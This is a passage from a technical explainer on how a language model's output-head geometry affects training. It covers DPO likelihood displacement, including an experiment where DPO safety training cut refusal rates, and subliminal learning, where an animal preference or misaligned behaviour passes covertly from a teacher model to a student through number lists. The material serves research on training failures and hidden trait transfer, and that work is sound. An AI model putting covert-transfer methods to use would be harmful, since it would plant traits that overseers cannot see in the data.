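To test whether it matters how fast the head learns, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the head's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times the normal rate. In the slow run, the step-512 head lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after rotation. In the fast run, hidden states from each step worked best with the head from the same step. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats across the runs.

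This is better evidence that a head can lag, but each setting had only one run. The head also contained about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. And the experiment didn't change the head alone, because a different head leads to different hidden states.

The reason is in the training updates. If the correct next token is y, training moves each row and the hidden state in these directions:

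row of token v: (1 − p_v) h if v = y, and −p_v h otherwise

hidden state: w_y − Σ_v p_v w_v

During training, the correct token's row in the output head moves towards the hidden state, and all other rows move away from it. The hidden state is pushed towards the correct token's row and away from the average of all rows, weighted by their tokens' current probabilities. The weights in the model's body learn only through this push on the hidden state, which is a weighted sum of the head's rows.

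If the output-head rows for tokens A and B overlap, each text that continues with A trains the body to move the hidden state in a direction that also tends to raise B's logit. Over many updates, the body could learn to promote both tokens by its own computation. A dependency that the head induced could then become internal to the body, and removing the overlap after training wouldn't undo it.

Researchers disagree about whether this route through the head also harms training. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that the learning signal loses 95–99% of its size between the logits and the hidden state, because tens of thousands of numbers are compressed into a much smaller space. It attributes slower training and the failure to learn some simple patterns to the head. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) kept the logits and the head's own updates the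 same and removed directions only from the signal sent to the body. These experiments did not establish that the normal loss of signal is harmful, and Murugan notes that the lost part still trains the head. Neither paper disputes that the body's learning signal passes through the head's rows.

### A head that isn't linear

A different kind of head can change what the body needs to compute. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear head can get all four right, because both pairs average to (0, 0), which gives them the same average margin between "yes" and "no". A nonlinear head could multiply the two numbers and answer "yes" when the product is positive. With a linear head, the body has to do that multiplication first.

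Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The model had a small nonlinear network in place of the usual output head, and it reached about 95% accuracy on unseen problems. A linear probe trained on the same hidden states, without changing them, reached only about 20%.

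The hidden states clearly contained the information, since the nonlinear head used it. In Santoso and colleagues' terms, most of the probe's failure must be a mismatch between the probe and the hidden states. Still, the probe's 20% accuracy is far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing among 97 answers, so part of the solution was available in linear form.

Earlier work found that transformers often solve modular arithmetic by arranging numbers in a circle, so a calculation becomes a rotation. In some other runs by Saurez and colleagues, this circle appeared despite the nonlinear head, and the linear probe succeeded. With a nonlinear head, the body can therefore produce hidden states that a linear probe can't decode, but it doesn't have to.

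Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear heads are one reason why linear methods work so well on language models. This is partly true by definition. If a linear head gets 95% of answers right, a linear probe with the same weights does too. The experiment also shows that training may find another kind of solution when the head allows it. The division of work between head and body therefore isn't fixed before training, and swapping the head afterwards can't show what the body would have learned with a different one.

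The experiment is a weak basis for claims about large models. Saurez and colleagues don't report a matching run with a linear head or say how many runs produced each kind of solution. Modular division also has only 97 possible answers, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in a typical hidden state, so the task doesn't force rows to overlap as a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens does. The experiment supports the claim that the type of head can affect what the body learns, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's structure comes from its head.

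## Preference training that raises the wrong token

Training can also produce a false link between tokens. When a model learns to prefer one token to another, a third token that appears nowhere in the training example can become more likely. Overlap between the output head's rows is enough to cause this, so the increase isn't evidence that the model associates the tokens in its layers.

### The effect of one training step

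Suppose a model trains on one example, with hidden state h and predicted probabilities p. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the error e = p − y, where y is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other token. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the head's weight matrix by −η e hᵀ. In a second context, with hidden state h′, this update changes the logits by −η (h · h′) e.

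The body changes too, through the push on the hidden state, which is −Wᵀe. If J and J′ hold the derivatives of h and h′ with respect to the body's weights, those weights change by −η JᵀWᵀe, and h′ therefore changes by −η J′JᵀWᵀe. Writing K for J′Jᵀ and adding the two effects gives

Δz′ = −η [(h · h′) e + W K Wᵀ e]

This is accurate for small steps because the term it leaves out, the product of the two changes, is proportional to η². It also assumes an untied head.

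If the two hidden states point in similar directions, the head-update term, (h · h′) e, raises the correct token's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. This term doesn't depend on row overlap. The body-update term is W K Wᵀ e. First Wᵀ turns the errors into a push on the hidden state, then K carries that push from the training context to the second context, and finally W turns the result into changes in the logits.

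Now suppose that K is a multiple of the identity matrix, kI. The body then carries every push over without changing its direction, so it holds no link between particular tokens. The body-update term still changes token i's logit by

−η k Σ_j (w_i · w_j) e_j

An error on token j therefore changes token i's logit in proportion to the overlap between their rows. With the rows A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), suppose A is correct and each token has probability one third. The errors for B and C are equal, so the head-update term changes their logits by the same amount. But the body-update term changes the logits of A, B and C by 0.47, −0.20 and −0.60 times ηk, so B's logit rises relative to C's only because of the rows.

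If K instead turned a push along (1, 0) into one along (0, 1), training on A could raise C through an internal dependency, even though their rows are at right angles.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, prove the same split for classifiers, whose extra bias term adds 1 to h · h′. They use it to explain why training the head first and then the whole network works well. Only the body-update term contains the rows, and it contains them twice, so doubling the length of every row makes that term four times as large for the same errors and K. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more general formula from Ren and Sutherland, which combines both terms in one matrix and so doesn't show which effects come from the rows. Both versions also apply to a student model that trains on a teacher's output.

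### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response, y⁺, is preferred and the other, y⁻, is dispreferred. The loss is

−ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − ln(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of π(y⁺) to π(y⁻) grows. The preferred response y⁺ can therefore become less likely while the loss falls, as long as the probability of the dispreferred response y⁻ drops proportionally more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

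If both responses are single tokens, the loss depends only on the difference between their logits. Apart from a positive factor, the error is −1 for the preferred token, +1 for the dispreferred token and 0 for everything else. The head-update term therefore changes only those two logits, and any other token's logit can change only through the body-update term.

For example, suppose "Yes", "No" and "Never" have the rows below, and the hidden state is (−0.5, −2). DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the "No" row minus the "Never" row, which is (0.5, −1). If only the body trains, a full step in that direction takes the hidden state to (0, −3).

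| Token | Row | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.239 | 0.488 |
| No | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.649 | 0.488 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.25 | −3 | 0.113 | 0.024 |

The model now favours "No" over "Never" more strongly, as intended, but the probability of "No" has fallen and that of "Yes" has doubled. "Never" is more negative than "No" in this example, so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". If the row for "Yes" were (0.8, 0.4), at right angles to the push, its logit would stay the same and "No" would keep a probability of about 0.74.

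Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether it agreed. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

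| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
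| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Some shifts are harmless, such as from "Yes" to "yes", but a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. The reversals happened when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings. Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples, long responses, or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary. Displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token responses, and similar results appeared without the initial fine-tuning.

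Razin and colleagues study this as a training failure. It could also mislead someone looking for internal links, although this is an inference from their results. A researcher who saw only the rise in "Yes" might naturally suspect that the model had changed its judgement of the statement.

### What the theorems assume

For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the preferred token's probability changes at a rate proportional to

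(w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋) + (1 − p₊ + p₋) |h|²

Here w₊ and w₋ are the rows of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, p₊ and p₋ are their probabilities, and w̄ is the average of all rows, weighted by the current probabilities. The part with |h|² comes from training the head itself and can't be negative. The preferred token therefore loses probability only if the part with the rows is negative and larger in magnitude.

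That is more likely when w₊ and w₋ have a large overlap, or when tokens that are already likely have rows aligned with w₊ − w₋, as "Yes" does in the example. Adding the same vector to every row changes how much each factor contributes, but not their combined effect. A second theorem describes where the probability goes. The log-probability of each other token z changes at a rate proportional to w_z · (w₊ − w₋), plus an amount that is the same for all of these tokens.

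The proofs treat each hidden state as a set of numbers that training can adjust directly, rather than as a network's output. In the formula for one training step, this makes K the identity matrix for a context's effect on itself and zero between different contexts. The proofs therefore assume that there are no internal dependencies. The theorems also describe the rate of change at one moment, with an extremely small learning rate, not the result of a whole training run.

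The theorems show that the head's geometry is enough to raise "Yes", but not that it accounts for the whole rise in OLMo-1B. A real K can be much larger or smaller than the identity, which changes the balance between the two terms, and it can also link particular tokens. Still, Razin and colleagues report that a large part of w₊ − w₋ was often at right angles to w₊, which explains how the push could favour words unlike the preferred one. A more direct test would be to remove the overlap between "Yes" and w₊ − w₋ before training and see whether "Yes" still rises.

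They also prove that, with one prompt and one-token responses, the preferred token can't lose probability if the hidden state is fixed. This counts against an explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who also studied a model with fixed hidden states. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down a dispreferred token mostly moves its probability to tokens that are already likely, and proposed that this "squeezing effect" causes displacement. In the one-prompt setting, the upward push on the preferred token always offsets the squeezing effect. The proof doesn't cover several prompts, because training on one prompt can lower the probability of another prompt's preferred token when the two prompts have similar hidden states.

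### Similar hidden states and the CHES score

Most responses contain many tokens, and the head uses the same rows at every position. When training lowers the probability of the dispreferred response, it changes those rows, and the change affects the preferred response wherever the two have similar hidden states. Razin and colleagues show that each pair of positions contributes the dot product of the two hidden states times a coefficient, which is the dot product of the errors at the two positions. They found that these coefficients were mostly positive, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

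CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A higher score predicts more displacement. In the score, H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 0), the score is 12 − 10 = 2. If H⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more after training on sets with higher scores and rose after training on sets with low scores. Ranking pairs by how similar their text was, or by the dot product of their final hidden states, didn't predict these falls.

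The score tends to be higher when the dispreferred response is long. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive on this dataset, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms. A normalized version corrects for this by dividing each part of the score by the lengths of the responses involved.

CHES doesn't include the head's rows, so its success isn't evidence that row overlap causes displacement. Its formula comes from the head-update term, which depends on h · h′. In a real network, however, CHES could also partly reflect K, because contexts with similar hidden states may use the body's weights in similar ways.

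### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a separate model classified each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied, and used a reward model to pick the preferred response when both refused or both complied. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its prompts.

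The two models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. Training on these data lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and the rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering still worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

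Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. So some of the benefit may come simply from training on clearly different responses, which one could select without measuring hidden states. The experiment is strong evidence that training on similar responses can backfire, but much weaker evidence about the output layer, because the responses are long and the whole network determines their hidden states.

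### Later results on displacement

Later experiments also found displacement in other settings. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found severe displacement in a Llama model trained on summaries and in Qwen2-0.5B trained on UltraFeedback. A modified loss reduced it in both. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a term to reward the preferred response largely suppressed the fall in that response's probability, although the study didn't test the same training without the term.

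Researchers still disagree about the cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes displacement to preferred and dispreferred responses having similar meanings, and tries to limit displacement by reducing the weight on the dispreferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) is more cautious about the evidence from Razin and colleagues, concluding only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others". *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, still uses the squeezing effect as its explanation.

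CHES now looks more doubtful as a general filter. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that filtering UltraFeedback by CHES gave worse results than plain DPO at both settings tested. The better setting scored 8.13 and 13.91 on two measures of alignment, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 for plain DPO. This doesn't contradict the refusal experiment, because pairs that cause displacement may still teach a model something useful about ordinary requests. Razin and colleagues had left open whether filtering would help with general instruction following.

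These later results are about when preferred responses lose probability and how to prevent it. They don't show whether row overlap explains why "Yes" in particular gains probability.

### Comparing head updates with full updates

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares updating only the head with updating the whole network. The researchers studied a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Every token in a correct answer gets the same positive weight, called its advantage, and every token in a wrong answer gets a negative one. A positive advantage is meant to raise a token's probability and a negative one to lower it, but nearly half of the tokens moved the other way. This largely stopped when the researchers trained only on correct answers, so the two kinds of answer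 must have been affecting each other.

For a small step, the log-probability of token j changes by approximately

(η/N) Σ_k A_k (g_j · g_k)

Here j and k number the N tokens in the batch of answers, A_k is the advantage of token k, and g_j is the gradient of token j's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. The dot product g_j · g_k measures how strongly training on token k affects token j. Computing it for a whole network is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues used only the gradient for the head:

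g_j · g_k ≈ (h_j · h_k)(r_j · r_k)

where r is the negative of the error e. This output-layer proxy predicts that training on one token mainly affects other occurrences of the same token, and only where the model was unsure of both. If the model gave each occurrence a probability of 0.2, r_j · r_k is at least 0.64, but at a probability of 0.95 it can be as low as 0.0025. Different tokens usually have a value near zero.

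This supports their cancellation hypothesis. Tokens that appear in both correct and wrong answers receive opposite updates that largely cancel, leaving a stronger signal for tokens more typical of correct answers.

To test the predicted coupling for a candidate token, they masked selected other tokens out of the loss, repeated the update, and compared the candidate's log-probability with its value after the normal update. The boost rate is the share of candidates whose log-probability was higher with the selected tokens included.

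| Tokens removed | Boost rate, head only | Boost rate, full update | Average boost, head only | Average boost, full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6% | 50.2% | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Same token, predicted with low confidence | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.030 | 0.031 |

The two kinds of update gave almost the same result, so the proxy identifies tokens that influence each other during full training. The proxy is less accurate for individual tokens. When Cheng and colleagues compared full updates with head-only updates on the same answers, a token's probability moved in the same direction only about 70% of the time.

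The close match in the masking test doesn't show that the body's contribution is small. With the body included, the coupling between j and k is

(h_j · h_k)(r_j · r_k) + r_jᵀ W K Wᵀ r_k

The proxy leaves out everything after the plus sign, the only part that contains the head's rows. For two occurrences of the same token, both parts will usually be positive if K roughly preserves directions. The boost rates could therefore agree even if the body had a large effect. The test also used tokens that the proxy predicted would be strongly coupled, so it couldn't reveal couplings the proxy misses.

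The couplings that the output-layer proxy misses include those created by overlap between different tokens' rows in the output layer. Suppose "cat" is the next token in one context and "cats" in another, and each is unlikely in the other's context. The proxy may predict almost no coupling between them, but if K is kI, the part it omits contains k(w_cat · w_cats), which can be large.

For small steps, the proxy is exact when only the head trains. The masking results also support using it to find repeated, uncertain tokens that are likely to reinforce each other in full training. But it isn't enough to show whether training on one word raises a different one. Testing that would require masking tokens whose rows overlap with the candidate's and comparing the full update with the head-only one. A difference between the updates would show that the body's learning mattered, but telling whether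 the coupling came from the rows' overlap or from K would also require editing the rows.

The optimizer matters too. The first step of the widely used Adam optimizer depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient, not its size, so an Adam update needn't move another token in proportion to the row overlap, even if K is a multiple of the identity. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the masking test with plain gradient descent.

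## Owl and 087: a disputed link between an animal and a number

Subliminal learning links tokens that seem to have nothing in common, unlike the case where preference training on "No" and "Never" raises "Yes", another answer to the same question. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, although its training data mentioned no animals. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, and that misaligned behaviour can transfer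 too.

### From owl to 087 and back

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the output head links the animal to particular numbers. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the teacher's probability of "owl", even while it writes numbers.
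2. Raising "owl" also raises entangled numbers such as "087", so these appear more often in the training data.
3. Training on the data raises "087" in the student, which also raises "owl".

"It's Owl in the Numbers" attributes the link between "owl" and "087" to the softmax bottleneck, because the output matrix has too many token rows for them all to be at right angles to each other. On this account, the link is a head-induced dependency. Raising the probability of either token would also raise the other's, because the dot product of two rows is the same in either order. But the bottleneck theorem doesn't imply a link between any particular pair of tokens.

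To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told the model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and found the number with the highest probability at the position where the model would answer "owl". Such numbers are still very unlikely answers, but Zur and colleagues argue that the effect becomes visible because the teacher writes about 30,000 numbers. If the owl instruction raised a number's probability from 0.1% to 0.12%, its expected count would rise from 30 to 36, an increase hardly larger than the usual chance variation of five or six. The student would need to pick up many such small shifts together.

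### Evidence from prompts and datasets

Zur and colleagues first tested the link without any fine-tuning. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1%, which put it among the five most likely answers. When they told the model to love 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning worked for 7 of 18 in the original study. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. Zur and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a shared cause. It is weak evidence, because lists of 12 and 7 animals chosen at random from the same 18 would share four or five on average.

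They also counted numbers in the original study's datasets. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in the dataset from the teacher told to love that animal than in the other datasets. They could often tell from the counts which animal a dataset was meant to transmit. This failed for elephants, among others, but fine-tuning had also had little effect for those animals. The counts are the best support for the second step because they show that telling the teacher to love an animal changes which numbers it writes, and that its answer to a different question partly predicts the change.

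In the last test, which used GPT-4.1 nano, the success rate of transfer for owls fell from 60% to about 28% when the teacher could choose only tokens with a probability of at least 0.05. Zur and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to subliminal learning but don't fully explain it. Because the threshold removes every unlikely token, entangled or not, the drop doesn't show that entangled numbers in particular were responsible.

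All four results show only that certain animals and numbers are associated in what the model writes and answers. None of the tests measured or changed a row, so the claim that overlap between rows causes this association is an inference.

### Why the prompting test bypasses the number's row

A number in the prompt reaches the model through the input table. The body processes it and produces the hidden state h, and the logit for "owl" is w_owl · h. The number's row in the output head affects only the number's own logit. In an untied model, a researcher could replace that row with any vector and the logit for "owl" would not change.

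Row overlap could still matter indirectly. An instruction to love 087 may make the body push the hidden state towards the row for "087", as it would to output that number, and "owl" becomes more likely because its row overlaps. But the body could equally push the hidden state towards the row for "owl" directly. To tell these explanations apart, one could subtract from the row for "owl" the part that lies along the row for "087" and run the same prompt again.

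The size of the effect also counts against overlap as the main cause. For "cat" to go from 1% to 90%, its logit has to rise by about 6.8 relative to the other tokens. Suppose "23" has a single row, equal in length to the row for "cat", and the cosine between them is 0.05. A push along the row for "23" would then have to raise the logit for "23" by about 136, and the model would answer "23" instead of "cat". With a cosine of 0.5, the logit for "23" would have to rise by only 13.6, which is more plausible if the number started out as a very unlikely answer. So only a large overlap could produce this result, unless the body lowered the logits for numbers by some other route, in which case the body would cause much of the effect.

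The body might also have learned the association from text, which would make it an ordinary internal dependency. One reader of the post noted that an old book on American birds shows the snowy owl on plate 121, which could link that number to owls. A commenter on a later critique of the hypothesis suggested that "087" looks like "OWL" written in digits. Both are guesses, and the reader who raised plate 121 said its effect on several chatbots was weak.

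### Whether 087 is a token at all

The output-layer rows for "owl" and "087" can overlap only if both rows exist. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) found that the Llama 3 vocabulary has 1,110 tokens made up of one to three digits. These cover every possible string of those lengths, including ones with leading zeros, so "087" is a single token in Llama. Qwen3 models instead split numbers into individual digits.

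Qwen2.5, the model in Zur and colleagues' prompting test, very probably also splits numbers into single digits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training on number lists as matching a distribution of digits. If so, Qwen2.5 has no row in its output layer for "087" or "23". The whole-number tokens may come from Llama. Someone who worked with the code that Zur and colleagues released reports that it uses Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

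When a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a link from "23" to "cat" must involve the model's body. The output head has one row for "2" and one for "3", and these rows are the same whatever order the digits appear in. If 23 makes "cat" more likely and 32 doesn't, the body must have combined the digits.

Velmurugan tested whether the two-way association holds when a model splits numbers into digits. For each animal, the test correlated how likely each number is when the model is told to love the animal with how likely the animal is when the model is told to love the number. The average correlation across numbers was 0.109 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was −0.050 and −0.048 in two small Qwen3 models, using the probability of all three digits in sequence.

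When Velmurugan averaged the score per digit and pooled numbers of different lengths, the Qwen3 correlations became positive, at 0.097 and 0.233. These correlations came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and disappeared among numbers of the same length. The Qwen3 models have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and differ from Llama in many ways, so splitting numbers into digits may not be why the association is missing.

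### How much the rows overlap

Readers of Zur and colleagues' post objected that it never measured the overlap between "owl" and "087". One added that having fewer dimensions than tokens doesn't force tokens to overlap much, because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the best match to "owl" among 1,110 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.05.

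The hypothesis could still work for a whole dataset even if no single number overlaps much with "owl", because many weak overlaps can add up. Suppose the teacher shifts the frequency of each of Llama's number tokens in proportion to that token's overlap with "owl". Suppose also that training then pushes the student's hidden state along the sum of the number tokens' rows, weighted by those shifts. If the rows are random and equally long, this combined push has a cosine of about 0.46 with the row for "owl".

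But this argument fits Llama-3.1-8B better than Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Nief and colleagues found strong transfer for several animals in Qwen and almost none in Llama. Qwen has only ten digit tokens and a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, so the same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.05. Trained rows aren't random, so the real overlaps could be larger in both models.

Zur's group presented a later version of its work, *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Velmurugan credits that paper and one by Chauhan and Shah with showing that the geometry of the rows identifies effective numbers. Velmurugan then measured how well the geometry identifies them for 18 animals and all 1,110 numbers.

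| Average over 18 animals | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the animal-to-number and number-to-animal scores | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Correlation between row cosine and the number-to-animal score | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| The same, minus the average result with the other animals' rows | 0.155 | 0.046 |

The row cosine predicts which numbers favour an animal, but correlations of 0.188 and 0.108 correspond to only about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation between numbers. The correlation between the two directions is even weaker. The three-step hypothesis requires that the numbers "owl" raises also raise "owl", and in these models this happens only slightly more often than by chance. Velmurugan computed the cosines without centring the rows, which is a reason for caution.

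Velmurugan also tested how deep in the network the number starts to control the answer. Velmurugan took the state at the answer position from a prompt about one number, inserted it at the same depth into a prompt about another, and ran the remaining layers. A coefficient of 0 means the inserted state had no effect on the animal's final score, and 1 means it fully determined the score. Halfway through the network, the coefficient was 0.04 in the 8B model and 0.77 in the 70B model. Three quarters of the way through, it was 0.59 and 0.94. So the body brings the number's influence to the answer position well before the output head. The experiment doesn't show what form that influence takes, and the head could still add to it.

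Row geometry may be somewhat better at predicting which animals transfer through fine-tuning. Across 16 animals, Velmurugan found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the geometry measure and published transfer results, but the correlation didn't meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. The strength of a steering vector (a vector added to the model's internal state to make it favour an animal) had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the transfer results.

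### Two models with nearly the same rows

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The two versions have almost the same output head, with a correlation of 0.979 between their row similarities. But telling the model to love a number made the matching animal more likely for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned version and only 1 of 20 in the base version.

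Row overlap alone therefore isn't enough to produce the effect. It could still be one of the causes, since a base model may ignore an instruction to love a number. In that case the body doesn't move the hidden state towards the number, and even a large overlap would make no difference.

Chauhan and Shah also warn about the usual way of measuring the effect, which divides an animal's probability after the prompt by its probability before. Rare animals start with tiny probabilities, so they tend to get enormous ratios. The starting probability accounted for 70% of the variation in these ratios between animals, but only 9% when they used the absolute rise in probability instead.

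This also weakens an earlier result. In *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, Chauhan (2025) tested 56 animal and number pairs and found a correlation of only 0.069 between row cosine and the size of the prompting effect. Ratios that mostly reflect how rare an animal is could hide a real relationship with the cosine. Chauhan also compared one pair per animal, whereas Velmurugan compared many numbers for the same animal.

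### A logit-lens check on the entangled numbers

Another critic of the hypothesis used the logit lens on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. If "owl" and its numbers are entangled, one might expect their scores to rise together through the layers. The study took ten animals and the five most entangled numbers for each, and measured how much each score differed between a prompt about loving the animal and a neutral prompt. On average, this difference rose by 0.18 per layer for the animals (standard deviation 0.08) and by 0.03 for the numbers (standard deviation 0.04).

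A small row overlap would also produce the flat slope that the critic took as a sign that the tokens aren't really entangled. With a cosine of 0.05 and rows of equal length, a number would gain only about 0.009 per layer while the animal gained 0.18. The result is therefore evidence only against a large overlap.

The study's other finding casts more doubt on how the numbers were chosen. An animal prompt tended to shift all the number logits by a similar amount. For peacocks, all the top numbers gained about 9, while for octopuses even the largest change was −0.06. A shift shared by all numbers can't affect which number the teacher writes, because it doesn't change their relative probabilities. Only the differences from the shared shift matter, and these formed a bell curve. The "entangled" numbers were in its upper tail, but picking the top few of a thousand numbers will always produce some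 that look special.

However, chance alone wouldn't explain why the selected numbers then appeared more often in the matching datasets. The study was one night's work on a single small model, and its author called the results suggestive rather than conclusive. The author also assumed that the same numbers are entangled in the 1B and 8B models.

### Number order and divergence tokens

The three-step hypothesis depends on how often each number appears, so the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. Cloud and colleagues had already tested this in the original study. They shuffled whole numbers within each reply and, in another version, across all the replies, so every number remained as common as before. Transfer fell drastically, and they concluded that most of the effect depends on sequences rather than specific numbers.

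This is probably the strongest objection to a simple frequency account. It doesn't rule out entanglement, because both kinds of signal could contribute. Rearranging the numbers also puts them where the student assigns them low probability, and the resulting large errors might mask any weak signal.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the hypothesis in two further ways in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 ICLR paper. If entangled numbers carry the preference, removing them should reduce transfer. If the teacher's low probabilities leak out through repeated sampling, transfer should shrink when the teacher always writes its most likely token. The paper concludes that subliminal learning needs neither general token entanglement nor this leakage. Nief and colleagues' results agree on the second point. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher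 always chose its most likely token, although the preference for eagles transferred better with more random sampling.

Schrodi and colleagues instead trace transfer to **divergence tokens**, the tokens in the owl-loving teacher's text where at least one teacher with a different favourite animal would have written something else. These make up roughly 5–18% of the text. Students that learned only from divergence tokens still picked up the preference, while students that learned only from the other tokens picked up little or none of it.

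The informative tokens are plausibly the ones on which teachers differ, but this doesn't explain how a number makes "owl" more likely. A divergence token could itself result from entanglement. If 087 and 412 are almost equally likely, a tiny boost from "owl" is enough to put 087 first. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* finds some support for both in Qwen2.5-7B, using a teacher that prefers certain answer letters. Leaving divergence tokens out of training cut the shift in the student's preference to a quarter of its size, within the range of noise, while token-entanglement geometry predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

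Schrodi and colleagues also found that training a single early layer is enough for subliminal learning. The change is then in the model's body, but the output head's rows could still play a role. As in preference training, the learning signal starts as a combination of those rows before it reaches the early layer, and the same rows convert the changed hidden state into token scores.

### Low-rank training and a learned direction

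Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from the training method. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

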